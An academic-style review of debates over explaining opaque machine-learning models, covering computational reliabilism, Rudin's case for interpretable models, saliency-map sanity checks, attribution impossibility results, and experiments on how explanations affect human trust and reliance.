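- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artifact of, say, a poor simplification.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations: developers draw on what has worked and failed before.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge and approve the system.

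Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency, by which they mean using one program to show how another works. The explaining program may be just as opaque, so its user needs a reason to believe it too. This is a fair objection to many post-hoc explanations, but not to a short rule list, which people can read without a second program. They are also inconsistent about transparency. They write that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

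They do not think a reliable result tells a doctor what to do. If an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both want to keep the baby safe. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

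Grote considers computational reliabilism promising but too vague. Its formal definition requires only that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that got its first results right by luck. A bad system could meet this standard by being better than a very bad one. Also, no one had worked out how to apply the four indicators to medical models, or how accurate and robust such a model has to be.

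Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes reliability as "not merely a matter of track record" but a propensity to give true outputs in most cases. Durán sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, fit with scientific concepts and theories, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. They come in degrees, and no single one guarantees reliability. This account makes reliability less vague, but Durán admits that the chapter doesn't settle how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict.

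One of Durán's examples shows why technical performance might not be enough. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. It gave a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal about 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.954). When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about as good as guessing, so it was not just memorizing photos. Durán says they still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used no such concepts.

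Durán therefore denies that being right most of the time is enough. The example doesn't fully support this, because Durán also doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photos. If it did worse, an ordinary reliabilist could reject it for its poor record on new faces. If it stayed accurate everywhere, there would still be strong moral reasons not to accuse people based on their faces, but it would be harder to say that its outputs were no evidence at all.

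Ferrario and colleagues extend computational reliabilism to a person and a model working together. A patient can be justified in accepting a diagnosis from a doctor who uses a model if the two together are reliable. A record of the pair making fewer errors than either the doctor or the model alone is evidence that they are. But such a record doesn't prove it, because a bad doctor and a bad model may do better together and still be bad. The record isn't necessary either, because a doctor who simply follows a perfect model will be reliable even though the pair can't make fewer errors than the model alone.

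### Accuracy and patients' health

Hatherley and colleagues argue that having the most accurate model is not enough, because patients benefit only if doctors use it well. People often reject advice from an algorithm that outperforms them. They are more likely to do so if they are experts, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque.

A more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. An opaque model is right 95% of the time, but they follow it in only half of their cases, so they are right in 87.5%. A readable model is right 90% of the time and they follow it in nine cases out of ten, so they are right in 89%. (This assumes that they choose at random when to ignore a model.)

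Accuracy also matters less for some uses. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some medical practitioners said they wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. These practitioners may care more about why the system picked an area than about how often it is right.

These are good reasons not to choose a model by its test score alone, but not necessarily reasons to prefer a readable one. In a trial that measured patients' health, an opaque model would do worse if doctors ignored its advice, and London supports such trials. Grote even credits London with pointing out that evaluations must look at clinical results as well as accuracy. If doctors reject a good model out of prejudice, training the doctors may help patients more than switching to a worse model.

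The two sides disagree mainly about what to do before anyone has run a trial. London would choose the more accurate model unless assured that a simpler one had offsetting benefits. Hatherley and colleagues think that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a lethal prejudice, but they accept that the risks of opaque models may eventually fall enough to justify using them.

### From one hospital to the next

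Grote mainly disputes the premise that tests on past cases show how a model will do on new ones. If a drug trial includes enough people from the relevant groups, its results often carry over to patients outside the trial. A model's results may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city, because that hospital may label its data differently, use other cameras or treat other kinds of patients. One model for detecting a diabetic eye disease had beaten specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting produced many images it could not grade. Durán gives a similar example, Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgment.

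A reliabilist can answer that each hospital should test the model on its own patients and repeat the test when something changes. This would work, but even if the model makes no errors, a hospital needs 3,000 cases with known answers to show that the error rate is below 0.1%. A small hospital might need years to collect them, and by then it may have new equipment and have to test again.

Grote thinks interpretability by design is the most promising alternative, and distinguishes a strong version from a moderate one. The strong version uses simple models such as decision trees, which Grote doubts can replace the best neural networks for analyzing images. The moderate version builds readable parts into a network. Barnett and colleagues did this in 2021 with a network for mammograms that compares a suspicious area with typical examples of lesions it has learned. Radiologists marked the relevant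 areas in some of the training images, and the training procedure penalized the network for using anything else.

On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the radiologists scored 0.91 and this network scored about 0.84. Grote notes that it was unclear how the network compared with an unrestricted one, and that nobody had yet shown that it reduced doctors' errors. Grote also accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work on new patients. Grote's preference for interpretable models rests partly on the value judgment that in medicine, stable performance matters more than a higher score under ideal conditions. The preference is reasonable if interpretable models are more stable. But if an opaque model found more cancers at every hospital that tried it, London's charge of lethal prejudice would apply to Grote's preference too.

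### When the doctor and the model disagree

Even a good local record may not help much with an individual patient. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that computational reliabilism tells doctors how to handle a disagreement with a model only if either the doctor or the model is demonstrably more reliable. It says these cases are rare, if they occur at all, and hard to establish. Such cases have probably become more common since then, because models have improved a lot.

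But suppose a model is clearly better than a doctor. It answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 95% of patients, the doctor does so for 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, they disagree about 140. The model is right about 95 of these and the doctor about 45. If the doctor knows only the two track records, the best policy is to follow the model every time, which gives 950 correct answers. A doctor who could also recognize those 45 cases where the model was wrong would get 995.

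This is the best argument for wanting more than a track record, because overall accuracy can't identify those 45 patients. An explanation might, for example by showing that the model relied on a text marker in the corner of an X-ray. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and models more accurate together. Experiments can test whether they do in practice. Other information could help too, such as a well-tested confidence estimate for each answer.

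### Trust in science without full transparency

Scientists constantly rely on colleagues' results that they can't check themselves. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that this requires trusting someone who can take responsibility for the result. If an opaque model classified the data, she says, nobody can take that responsibility, because nobody can explain the criteria behind each classification. She therefore denies that a good track record is enough reason to rely on a model in science.

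Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that by this standard no scientist could trust another, because human minds are opaque too. Peters describes a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to plaques in one region and says that she has trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. These are good reasons to believe her, though she can't be sure that they include everything that influenced her judgment. An opaque model with a suitable explanation method could, in principle, provide the same kind of reasons.

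The comparison counts against a demand for complete transparency, but it doesn't show that equal records deserve equal trust. Grote notes that neural networks tend to classify images by texture, which can include the lighting, while people go by shape. Other doctors have a fairly good idea of what might mislead a radiologist. They know less about what might mislead a network, so the same record is weaker evidence that the network will do well in a new setting.

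Peters does not claim that a track record is enough, and complains that Koskinen attributed this view to him. For scientists to trust the developers of an opaque model, he thinks that the developers must ensure five things:

- The model is accurate.
- AI experts have verified and validated it.
- Scientists in the field have helped to design and update it.
- Developers monitor and constrain it so that it stays reliable.
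- Its post-hoc explanations are understandable, plausible, consistent, and faithful and complete enough for the purpose.

The last condition goes beyond what London asks for. Peters also thinks that trust comes in degrees, so scientists could trust research that uses opaque models somewhat less than purely human research, rather than reject it. He puts the burden of showing reliability on developers, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* does the same for decisions about individuals. A person who is refused a loan usually can't run a statistical test of the bank's model, so the developers and the bank have to show that it is reliable.

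A perfect track record is enough for a patient who only wants a correct diagnosis, but not for a scientist who also wants to know how the world works. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that match a natural phenomenon on every possible input. One has the same internal structure as the phenomenon, and the other reaches the same answers in a different way. Because their outputs are identical, no test of those outputs could show which model has the right structure.

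## The argument that explanations of black boxes misdescribe them

A second model built to explain a black box can give the same answers but reach them in a different way. Rudin thinks this makes post-hoc explanations too unreliable for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. Her objection applies only to post-hoc explanation, and she favors inherently interpretable models.

### Why an explanation "must be wrong"

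The argument has five steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that reproduces most of what the black box does.
2. If it reproduced everything, people could use the explanation and throw away the black box.
3. So as long as they still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.
4. People can't be certain where.
5. So they can't fully trust the explanation, or a black box that they trust because of it.

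Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. That 10% is less of a problem than it sounds, because a bank that runs both models on 1,000 applications can see which 100 answers differ and withhold the surrogate's explanations for them. The other 900 are more worrying, because the two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

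The first step also doesn't fit every post-hoc explanation. The statement "With an income of 42,000, the bank would have approved the loan" can be true even though it leaves out most of how the bank's model works, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Rudin objects to incomplete explanations for other reasons, such as that they may leave out too much to make sense.

Afroogh and colleagues put the dilemma more cautiously. They argue that if the second model is known to be completely faithful, the first was never a black box. Otherwise, the second model is unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown. This version is harder to refute, but it doesn't account for explanations whose faithfulness people have measured and found sufficient for a particular purpose.

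### A perfect match for the wrong reason

The dispute over COMPAS shows how a surrogate can give the wrong reasons for a model's predictions. The news organization ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that seemed to show it depended on race. Rudin suspects that the effect came from the approximation, not from COMPAS.

A small invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, with 8 points at age 20, 2 points at 30 and 0 at 40. In the available records, everyone in group A is either 20 or 40, and everyone in group B is 30. An analyst who fits a linear model to age and group gets

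score = 16 − 0.4 × age − 2 (for members of group B only)

This formula matches every score in the records exactly. It also implies that members of group B score two points lower than members of group A of the same age, although the real score ignores group. The group term only corrects for fitting a straight line to a curve. Real groups overlap in age, so the error would usually be smaller, but it could still look like discrimination.

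Test cases that differed only in group would expose the mistake, but an analyst who has only past scores can't run them.

Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That seems right for ProPublica's model, which described a pattern in the scores. But the criticism doesn't show that COMPAS is free of racial bias, because other inputs could act as proxies for race.

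### Whether readable models are less accurate

Replacing black boxes is attractive only if the replacements are accurate enough. On data from Broward County, the short CORELS rule list and COMPAS had similar accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it without a standard learning algorithm. But Rudin reports that interpretable models also predict reoffending about as well as standard machine learning methods, for many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

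Short models also give users fewer chances to make mistakes. If 1% of the entries on a COMPAS survey contain a typing error, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries will have at least one, compared with 3% for the rule list's three inputs. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see it at once if they could read the model.

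Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability always requires giving up accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were sparse.

This evidence is good for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or the number of past failures. It is weaker for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages and hopes to build readable parts into the networks. In the pneumonia project, the neural network was more accurate than the readable rules. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) agrees with Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree.

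So there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but there may be one for a particular task. Rudin had not found a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box, but allowed that one might exist. Rudin also proposed requiring organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would help settle whether that task involves a trade-off.

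### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly affected a network's output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photo, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute. Maps like these show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, which gradually destroyed everything the network had learned. If a map explains the network's reasoning, it should change as the weights are replaced.

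Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not, however much of the network the researchers randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photo of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomized many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original map almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

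For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels and could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognized it. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. People may find such a map convincing because the outlines it shows are in the picture.

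Whether a saliency method passes the tests depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong.

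Researchers still use the test this way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found that the maps changed considerably when the weights were random. The paper took this as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the test cannot show that.

### Deception and disagreement

The failures above were accidental, but a company may also want to hide how its model works. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated by race on COMPAS data. In the most successful versions, LIME never ranked race as the most important feature, and SHAP failed to do so in 84% of cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense. Until such defenses are reliable, an explanation that shows no discrimination is poor evidence that a vendor's model is fair. An audit of outcomes like the one for the bank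 would still detect the discrimination in these models, because they treated the two racial groups so differently.

Even honest users get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

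The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation was 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

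Disagreement between these explanations doesn't prove that any of them is false. In the loan example, income had a positive surrogate weight and a negative attribution, and both were correct because they measure different things.

People use different explanation methods as if they all answered the same question. One data scientist had seen two explanations of a refused loan, one in which bankruptcy counted toward refusal and one in which it counted against, and thought the prediction could be trusted only if the first was right. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or no way to decide.

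*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to fix this by training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so explanations would still need to be checked against the model.

### What attributions can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing at questions people often use them to answer, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output.

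Suppose a bank scores people by income alone, and a method explains the score of someone who earns 30,000 by comparing it with the score at 40,000. The score is 0 at 30,000 and 0.5 at 40,000, so the attribution is −0.5. In one possible model, the score rises steadily between these points. In another, it falls to −0.1 at 32,000 and then climbs to 0.5. Earning 2,000 more would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second, but the attribution is −0.5 in both cases because it depends only on the scores at 30,000 and 40,000.

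The theorem generalizes this example under three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the comparison cases. Linear means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
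- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and some of the comparison cases lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behavior near the case with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

Now suppose a user tries to tell two kinds of behavior apart from the attribution alone. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right about any model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. The theorem says that

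specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which is as good as the theorem allows.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that attributions mislead people about most real models. It doesn't apply to linear models, like the bank's original formula, and plain gradients are reliable for questions about very small changes.

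Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict how the output would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

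A study of cancer trials, for example, took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. By the theorem, that conclusion doesn't follow in general.

The paper's solution is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model many times. For example, the question might be whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects a network's output. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 queries would detect an effect of more than 1% at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method can't replace attributions in general, but it supports Krishnan's advice to start from the goal.

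### False understanding

These results would matter less if people treated explanations as rough guides, but Babic, Gerke and colleagues worry in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that they won't. They call the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold", as quoted in the blog post *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), because the explanations are unlikely to help people understand the model's inner workings. For example, a doctor might feel that she understands a diagnosis when she has only read a plausible account of it.

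Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn against requiring explanations of medical AI. Many of the devices that US regulators had cleared used black boxes, so requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, by Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), replies that an explanation need not replicate a model's reasoning to be useful. It can help doctors understand how the system behaves, which is called functional understanding, and justify decisions they make with it. A driver can know that a car skids on ice without knowing how the brakes work. But functional understanding still requires an explanation that describes the model's behavior correctly, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients often aren't a good guide to that behavior.

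Afroogh and colleagues prefer expert verification to post-hoc explanation. They want experts to follow set protocols and check predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They still consider explanation methods useful for debugging, and they do not criticize inherently interpretable models. They also cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems. It found that most supported users poorly, and that the most helpful kind, which lets people interact with the system and adapt it, was the rarest.

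Verification avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations because it doesn't involve describing what happens inside the model, but it has the same problems as track records. The pneumonia model's predictions matched real outcomes, and only medical knowledge could have made an expert suspicious of them. An expert who checked a sample of predictions might have noticed that the predicted risks for patients with asthma were oddly low, but only if the sample included enough of those patients. A bank also can't verify its prediction about a borrower it refuses, because it never learns whether that person would have repaid.

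One neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine. Rudin concedes that even an "explainable" model, a term Rudin uses disapprovingly, would have exposed this. This favors keeping explanations as well, because an explanation can reveal a mistake that large even if many of its details are wrong.

### Explanations as idealized models

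*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends post-hoc explanations as idealizations, or deliberate simplifications, of the black box. Scientists often learn from models they know to be false. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it still helps people understand why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure. On this view, an explanation can likewise help people understand a decision without matching the black box perfectly or using a similar algorithm.

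This is a good answer to the claim that explanations are useless because they "must be wrong", but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is good. In the abstract for a talk, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher says that explanation models serve as idealized representations "when things go well".

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to separate useful idealizations from deceptive ones, and gives an example of an idealization that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later dropped. *SIDEs* points out that falsity alone can't have been the problem, because the ideal gas law is false too.

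The difference seems to be whether the distortion affects the answer people want. The nitrogen model distorted the picture of who was responsible, which was the question in dispute. ProPublica's linear model may also have distorted the answer people wanted, since assuming a linear effect of age is harmless for predicting scores but not for determining whether race matters.

Users therefore need to know where an explanation stops being accurate. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare post-hoc explanations to Newtonian physics, which works for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know those limits, but Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that explainable AI researchers generally don't test their approximations or say where they hold, so a layperson can easily mistake a description of one case for one of the whole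 model.

### From the model to the world

Scientists who use machine learning often want an explanation to tell them about nature as well as about the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can help with this if researchers state the limits of the explanations and test the hypotheses they suggest. Oh compares them to the explanations of human experts, who often make good decisions but describe their reasoning in ways that don't match what they paid attention to.

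The comparison with experts helps less than it seems to, because if experts misreport their reasoning, people have grounds to trust their decisions but not their explanations. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, citing Bilodeau and colleagues, so the defense may not cover SHAP or integrated gradients on the tasks where they failed. The defense is more persuasive when it relies on testing, because a scientist can get a good hypothesis from a bad explanation as long as they then test the hypothesis experimentally.

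Oh later took a narrower view in a paper with Jin, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, which separates two checks. Reliability compares a model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the world works, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model can't establish how something in nature works. The explanation can suggest how it might work, but only with support from existing theory or other evidence.

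Readable models can have this problem too. In the pneumonia project, the asthma rule described exactly what the model computed, but asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia.

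## What experiments show about explanations and trust

DARPA's programme aimed for explanations that would help people "appropriately trust" AI systems, and many later papers claimed that explanations would do this. Researchers have since tested the claim by showing people a model's answers with and without explanations. Explanations often make people more confident in a model and more likely to accept its answers. But on average, people make only slightly better decisions with explanations than with the model's answers alone.

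### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire. Agreement is how often their final decision matches the model's answer. Appropriate reliance also depends on whether the model was right, so researchers can measure it only if they know the correct answers and include some of the model's mistakes.

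Suppose a doctor uses a model to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model gets 80 of them right:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the doctor follows (of 80) | 68 | 74 |
| Wrong answers the doctor follows (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Agreement with the model | 76 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 78 |

The doctor now agrees with the model much more often and would probably report more trust in it. But the explanations led the doctor to accept six more right answers and eight more wrong ones, so the decisions got slightly worse.

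A study that leaves out the model's mistakes can't detect whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an accuracy gain from a test in which, as the researchers acknowledge, the advice was always correct. Anything that made people agree with the advice more often would therefore have improved their accuracy.

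### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions, but only some also saw its formula; for the others, the model was a black box. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Since the formula was the model itself, these experiments test the kind of transparency that Rudin wants, not post-hoc explanation.

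The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a control group with no model. After ten practice apartments, they worked through twelve more. For each one, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. They were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature black box. But they followed the predictions no more closely, even though copying the model would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate on average.

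The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. Their other two experiments support this:

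- In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes about as well as the others.
- In the fourth, which had 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse. With it, there was no significant difference.

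So a designer can easily avoid the harm. Even then, people with the formula did only as well as people with the black box. If the usual argument for transparency were right, they would have done better. The participants were laypeople who spent a short time with one simple model, and experts who know a model well might benefit more from seeing how it works.

### People and models of similar skill

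Several earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than the person and the model together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Explanations could raise accuracy in such a case just by making people defer to the model more often, and using the model alone would have raised it further.

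Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. For the law questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

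On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model scored 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when people also saw an explanation. The difference was not significant, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

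The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with it less in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases a person had picked didn't help either. Post-hoc methods can misdescribe a model, but this result suggests fixing them wouldn't be enough to improve people's decisions.

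### Clinicians with good and bad models

Clinicians might be better than online volunteers at noticing that an explanation makes no sense. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model, and others from models with a systematic bias.

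With the standard model's predictions and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level, a gain that includes the benefit of the predictions and any benefit of the explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. This is strong evidence against relying on image explanations as a safeguard in clinical diagnosis, because the clinicians had medical training and the model was bad enough to hurt their diagnoses.

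Other medical experiments measure the effect of explanations separately from that of predictions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 109 clinicians made more accurate diagnoses when they got a model's predictions. The average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on harmless moles rose from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, but clinicians trusted the model more and felt more confident in their diagnoses.

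The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

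### Irrelevant details about a discriminatory model

An explanation can raise trust without containing anything useful. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. On records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it was right 93.7% of the time. Because most candidates pass, it was less accurate than a model that predicts everyone will pass, which would have been right 94.8% of the time.

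The researchers showed this model's decisions on eight candidates to 83 people, whom they had randomly divided into three groups:

- The baseline group of 28 saw each candidate's profile, the model's decision, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it.
- A group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- A third group of 28 saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

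All of the information was correct, but none of it showed how the model worked. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model would have failed every Black man among them.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They followed it in 89.3% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 in the baseline group, and they were more satisfied with the explanations.

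The effects on perceived fairness were weaker. On a seven-point scale, the baseline group rated the model 3.9 for racial fairness, and both of the other groups rated it 4.8. The groups' ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. When participants described the model in their own words, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups, but no participant worked out the actual rule.

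The study was small, and its design was deliberately extreme. Correll and colleagues chose a very unfair model and picked information that would make it look good, so the experiment shows that irrelevant detail can mislead people, but not how often ordinary explanations do. The third group also got several additions at once, any of which could have caused the effect.

The experiment shows that a vendor can't use high trust ratings as evidence that its explanations are informative. It doesn't count against faithful explanations, because anyone who read "fails Black men, passes everyone else" would have seen the problem immediately. An audit of outcomes would also have exposed it, since the pass rate for Black men was zero.

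### Averages over many experiments

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task, so meta-analyses, which pool many studies, are a better guide to the typical effect. They usually report a standardized difference, the gap between the average scores in two conditions divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people did much better with AI than without it (effect size 0.64), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

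Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both (0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, people scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, relying on an AI appropriately may depend more on knowing the subject than on seeing how the model works.

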